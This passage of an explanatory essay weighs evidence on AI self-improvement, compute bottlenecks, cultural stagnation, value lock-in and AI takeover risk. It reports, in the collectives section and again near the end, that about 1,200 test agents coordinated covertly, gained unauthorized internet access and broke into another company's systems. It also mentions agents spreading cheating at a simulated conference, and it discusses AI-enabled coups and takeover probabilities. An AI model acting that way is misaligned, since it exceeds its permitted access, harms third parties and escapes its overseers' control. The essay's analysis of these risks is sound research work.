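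Chan and colleagues used the averages from the three fields to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI did all the research. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and found that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their averages include a λ of 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is odd because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. But with a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months. The result depends much more on r staying above 1 throughout.

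The historical estimates of r could be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so r might be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. The measure of effort is also rough, because Ho and Whitfill had to rely on counts of people who published papers.

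*Efficiency vs Capability* focuses on the computing needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The paper adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. For this it relies on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR of how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. That share depends heavily on which inputs count as plausible,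 so it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations where efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth of its range, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

### Four routes and seven frictions

Self-improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could also keep scaling up computing power, models and data, find fundamentally new methods, or combine many AI systems into collectives. The routes can reinforce one another. For example, more computing power would support larger collectives, which might discover new methods.

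AI self-improvement can be divided into three kinds, by analogy with human evolution. AI can improve its own design, as genetic evolution changed the human brain. It can produce proofs, tools and data that spare later systems from repeating work, much as culture does for people. It can also divide labour better and use the freed resources to run more specialists. Human genes change slowly, so most of our recent progress has come from culture and cooperation, whereas AI systems could also change their own design quickly.

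Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions and what might counter them:

| Friction | Possible counter |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run short | Simulations, self-play and model-generated data |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Research gets harder | AI that chooses better experiments |
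| The abstraction barrier | Learning through interaction, or collectives |
| The evaluation problem | AI that helps to build tests |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic and international competition |

They don't estimate how strong any of these will be. A shortage of human text mainly threatens scaling. The evaluation problem is most serious for self-improvement, which needs a reliable way to tell whether each new system is better than the last. A deliberate slowdown has some support within the industry. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

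### Collectives of ordinary systems

A company can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone. Similarly, a collective of AI systems could outperform human organizations even if each member were only about as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues would call such a collective superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would have to do so in at most a tenth of the time and in virtually every field.

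AI collectives would have advantages over human organizations. A developer can copy a trained AI system, including its memories, as many times as the hardware allows, while a company that trains an excellent engineer has only one. Identical systems can also share what they learn without having to explain it to one another.

Communication is also easier among AIs. If 10,000 employees each wrote a 500-word report every day, a manager reading 250 words a minute would need 333 hours to read one day's reports. Human organizations therefore use layers of managers, and details get lost between them. An AI manager could read every report. Genewein and colleagues also consider decentralized collectives, in which agents use prices and auctions to allocate work, as people do in markets.

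Adding agents has limits, however. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, more agents can make it at most ten times as fast. Running each agent faster would shorten some of the sequential steps, but not an experiment that takes a fixed time. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. In the hypothesis hivemind experiment, even ten different models produced only slightly more varied ideas than ten attempts by one model.

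Developers also do not always want agents to coordinate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This shows that large groups of agents can organize themselves, but may do so for the wrong purpose.

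Collectives of AI agents seem most likely to surpass human organizations on work that can be split into parts a program can check, such as a very long formal proof. The evidence is weaker for open questions. In 2026, 936 agents that did research within broad themes introduced new methods, concepts or problems much less often than people did.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improvement would then keep accelerating long enough to take them far beyond it. As one warning, he cites a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for decades.

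He gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The second is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The third is bottlenecks, and the fourth is physical limits. The smallest transistors, for example, are already about ten atoms across.

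His fifth reason is that ability grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistors per chip increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also criticizes the argument for an intelligence explosion in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that computers had kept doubling in ability with roughly constant effort, which would mean that each improvement made the next one easier. But Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed for each doubling of chip density had risen 18-fold.

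His second reason is less decisive than it looks, because r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, argues from historical evidence that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. But estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the historical evidence doesn't settle the question.

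Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) weakens the fifth reason by pointing out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. We can't determine from chess which scale measures intelligence. The same problem affects any argument for an intelligence explosion based on a graph of ability.

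Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and time horizons now do. But Forethought warns that a horizon could become infinite simply because a system stopped making mistakes on routine tasks. That system might still be unable to learn quickly or think of anything original.

The same paper partly supports Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose each AI system builds a successor twice as capable, and the first three generations take 12, 6 and 3 months. If training can never take less than three months, every later generation also takes three, and ability grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but no longer accelerating. Larger improvements per generation would make growth faster and could even keep it accelerating, but ability could not become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation kept shrinking towards zero.

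Forethought considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaced human researchers, settle at a much higher steady rate, and then level off as it approached some ceiling. The hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that acceleration would last. But society could have great difficulty adapting even without acceleration. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, it would increase about a thousandfold in less than four years.

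### Whether experiments would run out of computing power

Twenty million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to wait for computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They estimated σ, the same elasticity of substitution that determines how severe weak links are.

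If σ is above 1, careful planning can replace much of the experimenting, and the threshold for r applies. If σ is below 1, computing power caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58.

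That calculation leaves out the growing size of the models being improved. If a company doubles its computing power for research while its largest training run also doubles in size, it can run more small experiments but only the same number of full-scale ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

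Neither estimate is reliable, and the second is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divides its computing power, from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which meant assuming that the number of full-scale experiments was constant. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

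Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the computing power for one full-size run is enough for 1,000 tests. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, but these can easily miss inventions that help mainly at large scale. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for small experiments and full-size models in the same proportion, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Better judgement about what to test would help more, since the models in Epoch AI's test wasted some of their computing time on reruns.

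### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic's figures for code show the largest change. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

These numbers are weak evidence of how fast research is moving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. The volume of code can be misleading even as a measure of engineering. METR (2026) suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. AI may also mostly speed up the writing of low-value programs that nobody would have written before.

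Another of Anthropic's measures covers work closer to research. The company divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to help rate how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The share left to people therefore fell by about a quarter in five months. *Efficiency vs Capability* would predict a fall of more than half, though it uses a different standard for automation.

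If Anthropic's staff handed over that 26% and spent all their time on the rest, they would get through about 1.35 times as much work. Progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold gain and argues that about fivefold would be enough. METR's guess is 3.5-fold. If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, 1.35 times as much work would speed up progress by 6% to 18%, depending on which of these estimates is right. AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead, so the real effect may be larger.

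An acceleration of that size would be hard to detect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates that an index combining many benchmarks grew 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate depends heavily on one unusually strong model, and the index cannot show whether AI researchers caused the acceleration.

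Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and organizational investment. But The News International reported that Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

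Both statements can be true. The October finding compares the rate of progress with the earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where the gains came from. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do much of the work of improving AI and still only keep progress on its earlier trend, as extra researchers did for computer chips. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution, so his statement is weak evidence that progress has begun to accelerate.

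### Deutsch's alternative

Deutsch doesn't expect self-improving AI to leave people behind for good. If an artificial person is a universal explainer like us, it can't understand anything that we can't. Faster hardware would speed up its thinking, but people could use the same hardware to improve their own.

This is compatible with an r above 1, because r concerns how quickly a system makes progress and universality concerns what it can eventually understand. One disagreement is about what research requires. Models based on r treat research as a quantity that more copies of a program can supply. Deutsch thinks that creating explanations takes a kind of program that nobody has written yet. If he is right, running more copies of existing programs would not be enough. AI development is a favourable case for the models, since developers can often measure whether a change makes training cheaper.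 But if progress required a new explanation, systems that could not create one would stall until a person did.

The other disagreement is about who benefits from better hardware. Genewein and colleagues think AI would benefit disproportionately because it can copy itself, pool its experience and run at almost any speed, none of which people can yet do.

Suppose AI systems discovered each year what people need 100 years to learn. After ten years of constant study, people would be 990 years of study behind, even if they could understand every idea. They could catch up only if they learned to think much faster, or if the AI's progress levelled off and they had enough time.

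## How a civilization could stop creating knowledge

A society can stop learning even when its members are able to learn and have plenty left to discover. For most of history, people's tools, beliefs and customs changed little over a lifetime. Deutsch thinks their cultures prevented change, and that this could happen again.

### Ideas that survive by disabling criticism

*The Evolution of Culture* (Deutsch, 2023), an essay written in 1994, starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's concept of a meme, an idea that affects people's behaviour and can pass from one person to another. A meme spreads if its holders behave in ways that lead others to adopt it, whether or not it benefits anyone. Deutsch compares this with a species of bird that would be most numerous if every bird nested in April. A gene for nesting in March would still spread, because birds that nest early take the best sites,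 and there would be fewer birds as a result.

Cells copy genes directly, but people have to work out a meme, or idea, from what others say and do, and they can then change or reject it. Deutsch describes two ways a meme can survive this for many generations. Rational memes last because people criticize them and still find them useful. They tend to be true, since people want different things and a false idea is unlikely to suit them all for long. Anti-rational memes last by disabling their holders' ability to criticize them. For example, a story about a hobgoblin can last for centuries if the children who fear it grow up to frighten their own children with it. Since the hobgoblin doesn't exist, storytellers can give it any powers they like, which helps the story survive.

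Even a simple truth can change a society if people understand it. People who know that a fruit is poisonous may use it against their enemies or find that a small dose works as a medicine. A taboo on the fruit saves the same lives without suggesting new uses. Deutsch concludes that a society can stay static only if it passes on most of its knowledge as taboo and ritual. Such a society prevents new ideas mainly by raising children who can't think of any, and it uses inquisitions and secret police to catch the few people who have them anyway. Deutsch believes that coercing children makes them unable to think of new ideas, but says his argument doesn't depend on the method.

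### Why prehistory was nearly static

Early humans made clothes and campfires using knowledge that was not in their genes. Deutsch argues that a child could copy such complicated behaviour only by guessing what each step was for, which takes creativity. People with that creativity could also have invented things, and each invention would have made others possible. But almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so he infers that their cultures suppressed innovation more thoroughly than any later tyranny.

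According to *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* (2010), people made stone tools in a limited range of forms for hundreds of thousands of years, though their methods varied and truly new techniques occasionally appeared.

Small populations could explain this without any suppression. In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original but a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to include one of those. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

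−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much copies vary. If α is five times β, a group needs at least 84 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill, with α seven times β, it needs 616.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) found that the model largely holds up under more conservative assumptions, but that a later version, meant to explain the emergence of modern human behaviour, does not. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population matters much less in such models when complexity is defined differently.

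The evidence from living and recent societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. But for hunter-gatherers, who are a better guide to prehistory, *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that the risk of running short of food predicts complex tools better than population density does, and that over two thirds of tests have failed to support the population hypothesis. Deutsch objects that ancient Athens was far more inventive than the rest of the world, which had many more people. That is a fair point about cities with writing and trade, but we can learn little from it about scattered bands of foragers.

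Without writing, knowledge also disappears when the last person who has it dies. *On the antiquity of language* (2013) estimates that Europe had about a tenth as many Neanderthals as the modern humans who replaced them, and that local Neanderthal groups repeatedly died out. If groups die out before their inventions spread, archaeologists will find the same few tools everywhere, just as they would if everyone had been forced to conform. Simple skills seem to have survived such losses, since *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) finds no real break in African toolmaking between about 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. Poor transmission therefore explains the lack of complex tools better than it explains why simple ones changed so little.

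People and their ancestors made handaxes until 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) questions whether the design was entirely cultural. If toolmakers partly inherited it genetically, as some birds inherit parts of their songs, it could have persisted without anyone suppressing alternatives. People may also conform without coercion. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) links blind copying with the collective improvement of complex products. This makes sense because most changes to a design that many people have already improved will make it worse.

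Deutsch's explanation is easy to vary, a flaw he would criticize in others. He says that prehistoric children were "somehow trained" not to deviate, but his theory would predict the same things if the training had been different. We can learn almost nothing from stone tools about how people raised children. He also says that people in static cultures had no identity beyond their rank in a hierarchy. But the philosopher William MacAskill notes in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* (2022) that the hunter-gatherers who probably most resemble preagricultural people are highly egalitarian. This doesn't refute Deutsch, because egalitarian groups can still enforce conformity. His theory seems more convincing for later societies, whose records show people punishing new ideas, than for the Stone Age, when small populations and frequent losses could explain much of the stasis.

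### A static culture of artificial minds

Deutsch fears that artificial minds could repeat this history. He warns that evolving an artificial person could cause suffering, and that nobody knows how to prevent the evolved population from forming a static culture. He told Patel that for many generations, early humans probably used all their creativity to pass on memes. Evolved programs might likewise become creative enough to copy their elders but have no capacity left over.

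Artificial minds could also keep a culture static more easily than people can. Human memes change partly because every child has to guess them for themselves, but programs can copy an idea exactly. AI agents already pick up habits from one another, as when cheating spread at the simulated mathematics conference, but that was a single experiment, and Deutsch wouldn't regard those agents as persons.

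### Permanent stagnation as an existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. One of the paper's four classes of existential risk is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, where its capabilities would be close to the feasible maximum. In the other three, humanity dies out before maturity, reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it well but later ruins its prospects.

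Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three scenarios. Civilization could collapse and never recover, level off far below maturity, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle. The cycle needs a peculiar cause that destroys civilization every time without ever killing everyone, and that no later civilization learns to avoid. If each recovery had a 90% chance of ending in another collapse, the chance of 50 collapses in a row would be about 0.5%. Levelling off also becomes less likely over longer periods, because something will probably push civilization up or down. Bostrom suggests that a stable global regime could keep civilization at the same level by blocking new technology.

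Because this definition concerns technology, knowledge could keep growing during permanent stagnation, and it could stop growing in a civilization that reached maturity but lost interest in learning more. A long delay also doesn't count as permanent stagnation. Bostrom calls even several million years brief compared with the time a civilization could have.

### MacAskill's estimates

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats stagnation as a likely outcome for this century. His notes for the book give a 35% chance that economic growth slows towards stagnation, 30% that it speeds up, 25% that it continues as before and 10% that a catastrophe kills billions of people. His main reasons for expecting stagnation are that research is getting harder and the supply of researchers is limited. A summary of the book by the video channel A Happier World gives two historical examples. Scientific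 progress in the Islamic world slowed after the eleventh century, and living standards in ancient Greece stopped rising after about 300 BC.

One country that kept innovating could end a worldwide stagnation. MacAskill gives three reasons why the stagnation might still last for centuries or longer. The world could share one culture that discourages innovation, falling populations could leave fewer places where growth might restart, or repeated catastrophes could interrupt each recovery. He calculates that if stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length is over 1,000 years.

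*My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, puts the chance of stagnation at 5% and its expected length at 600 years. Five forecasters, including the reviewer, gave estimates between 1% and 10%. The reviewer expects advanced AI by 2100, and thinks some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation looked likely. The review also disputes how much harder research has become. In the book, MacAskill argues that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 without faster productivity growth. The reviewer thinks economic statistics miss much of the value of the internet, and that true productivity growth might be 5 to 50 times as fast as in 1800. Research productivity would then have fallen only 10- to 100-fold.

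MacAskill's 35% estimate now looks too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he co-wrote in 2025, sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and AI has advanced quickly since then. His argument about how long stagnation would last may hold up better, because it concerns what would happen if AI failed to restart growth.

A long stagnation matters because people would face the threat of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases throughout it without developing better defences. Suppose the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Over 200 years the risk adds up to about 18%, and over 10,000 years the catastrophe is almost certain. With MacAskill's probabilities for the two lengths, the total risk is about 26%. If the stagnation were certain to last its expected length of 1,180 years, the risk would be 69%. The expected length therefore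 greatly overstates the danger in this example, because most of that length comes from the 10,000-year stagnation, which is unlikely but almost certainly fatal.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

In the Works in Progress article *The Risks of Stagnation*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety, and that stopping now would keep it at that dangerous level. He and the economist Philip Trammell developed the argument mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

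Suppose the danger per year, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The danger that builds up between two levels is then

∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

where v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through level A. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the accumulated danger. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a 0.5% risk each year, the total risk is 39%. If technology gets through the same levels in 50 years, it is 22%.

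Growth can also pay for safety. Let x be the share of potential income that people consume, with the rest given up to reduce risk. In a simple version of the model, the danger δ is proportional to A^α x^β. If technology A doubles and people keep their consumption constant, x halves and δ changes by a factor of 2^(α−β). The danger falls if β is larger than α, which means that giving up consumption reduces danger more effectively than technology raises it. Richer people have good reason to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The danger then rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

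Whether faster growth lowers the total risk depends on what causes the danger. If each discovery carries a one-time risk, such as an experiment that could go wrong, making the same discoveries faster doesn't change the total. If rushing makes each discovery riskier, faster growth raises the total. If the danger per year at each level of technology is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of growth, the total is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed then halves the total if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2. Faster growth also doesn't help much if no level of technology is safe, or if governments respond badly.

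Governments may respond worse when events move faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century's technology arrives ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think faster, so the danger at each level of technology would probably rise.

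The model therefore supports faster progress in vaccines much more clearly than faster progress in AI. Much of the danger from AI comes from building and releasing systems that nobody can control, and rushing is likely to make that worse. MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, since it could also prevent stagnation. The reviewer thinks it would be bad, and puts the chance of AI taking over this century at 35%, compared with MacAskill's 3%.

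### How AI could make a society permanent

Institutions change because dictators die, their successors disagree, and later generations reinterpret written constitutions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AGI could store detailed goals, build systems that pursue them, use copies to check that those systems' goals have not changed, and defend itself. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

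Storing the goals is the easiest step. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year. A single copy would have a 63% chance of changing in a million years. If the institution keeps nine copies, compares them every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, a file of a trillion bits has about a one-in-eight-billion chance of any error in that time. This assumes that copies fail independently, but a hacker or a software fault could change them all at once.

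Making a system pursue the stored goals is harder, and developers can't yet do it reliably. Copying a system with slightly wrong goals a million times would only preserve the mistake, so an institution could last a very long time without pursuing what its founders intended.

Any system that learns may drift by reinterpreting its goals, but a system that never changes can't cope with new situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart earlier copies and ask them whether a new decision fits the original intention. That would work for familiar questions. But if the decision depended on concepts discovered 10,000 years later, the old copy would first have to learn them, and might change its mind while doing so. Deutsch holds that nobody can prove in advance what an artificial person will never think. The institution could reduce the risk of drift by running each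 copy only briefly before resetting it, or by using systems that are not persons in his sense, but either choice would probably make it worse at solving unfamiliar problems.

The institution also has to gain enough power. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and enable it to defend itself. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that this is close to assuming world peace. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains that a weaker arrangement might fail because competition can push societies in directions that almost nobody wants, as it did when farming spread. Assadi says that a world government, strong coordination among many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could stop this. Without any of these, a society that froze its values would risk losing to one that adapted.

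Later work makes agreement among the great powers seem less necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence could take over, and recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace both. This makes a takeover of one country easier to imagine, but the new rulers would still have to defeat or outlast rivals abroad.

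MacAskill puts the chance of values becoming locked in at over 80% if civilization lasts long enough, and at over 10% for this century, but he includes cases where several value systems survive together. The rulers of a locked-in society would also have to block new technology to produce Bostrom's permanent stagnation, which would make the society harder to keep stable. Bostrom notes that few dangerous technologies remain to be discovered after technological maturity. A society that stopped earlier could still face an unknown disease or a natural disaster without the knowledge to deal with it. Its rulers could allow research only on such threats, but useful discoveries often come from work that seemed unrelated, and any discovery might weaken the rulers' control.

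### Whether to constrain artificial persons

Deutsch thinks it would be wrong to try to make artificial persons safe by controlling their thoughts. In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he calls this slavery. He doesn't object to constraining present AI systems, which he doesn't regard as persons. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that an artificial person should have the same rights and cultural membership as a human, and would be morally entitled to rebel if denied them. He expects that one raised in an open society would usually become a decent citizen. He adds that forcing a mind to pursue a single aim makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

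He accepts some limits. Artificial persons who committed crimes would face courts, which could reduce their access to computers by fining them. The disagreement is mostly about controlling what an artificial person can want or think, and about restricting it before it has done anything wrong.

Many AI safety researchers favour restrictions because a capable system might have harmful goals from the start. *My take on What We Owe the Future* uses six steps from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith to estimate the risk by 2100:

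| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and is capable enough to gain power | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to use it | 85% |
| Avoiding systems that seek power is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 75% |
| Some of these systems cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| Together they permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
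| This destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 35%. Carlsmith first estimated 5% by 2070 and later raised this to over 10%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, since 50% at every step would give less than 2%.

Such a takeover might not end the creation of knowledge. MacAskill points out that AI systems would continue civilization afterwards, and that we don't know how good or bad it would be. If they were universal explainers, they might discover far more than people would have. The case for limits is therefore strongest for those who want people to take part in future progress, or who think that a system with narrow goals would stop seeking knowledge that didn't serve those goals.

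Deutsch would need evidence that artificial persons raised with full rights reliably adopt the values of the society around them. Human children often do, but they share an evolved psychology that a program might lack. He would also need to show that controlling a mind's aims impairs its creativity. Researchers could test something close to this by placing different restrictions on otherwise identical systems and comparing their work on open questions. Supporters of limits would need evidence that capable systems form lasting harmful goals without anyone intending it, that limits would restrain such systems, and that discovery would continue under those limits. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers during a test show that systems can do serious harm nobody asked for, but not that they have lasting goals of their own. Both sides also need a way to recognize an artificial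 person, which nobody has.

### When a pause becomes stagnation

A similar disagreement concerns dangerous knowledge in general. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball would destroy civilization. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* recounts his argument for stronger governments and global surveillance to keep people from inventing the most destructive technologies. Deutsch replied to Patel that each white ball, or beneficial discovery, reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge also protects us. His example was an asteroid that would once have ended the human race, but that we could now raise taxes to stop.

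Suppose the first draw has a 1% chance of being black. If every later draw is just as dangerous, we will more likely than not have drawn a black ball after 69 draws. If each white ball makes the next draw 10% less dangerous, the total risk stays below 10%, however many balls we draw. We have drawn no black ball so far, but that is consistent with both cases.

Despite his optimism, Deutsch accepts that people may choose which knowledge to seek first. Patel asked about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch said it would be reasonable in principle to pause this research until laboratories were safer, while continuing to study safety. He called this a scheduling problem, though he doubted that every laboratory would need to stop.

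A pause of this kind differs from permanent stagnation because other research continues and people can restart what they stopped. But if the background risk is 0.1% a year, ten more years at the same level of technology add about one percentage point of risk. Considering risk alone, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of the next step by more than that one point.

The greater danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. A worldwide ban might require the surveillance that Bostrom recommends, and a government with that power could use it to silence anyone who argued for lifting the ban. A pause is safer if people can criticize it freely, if its supporters state in advance what evidence would end it, and if it expires unless they agree to renew it.
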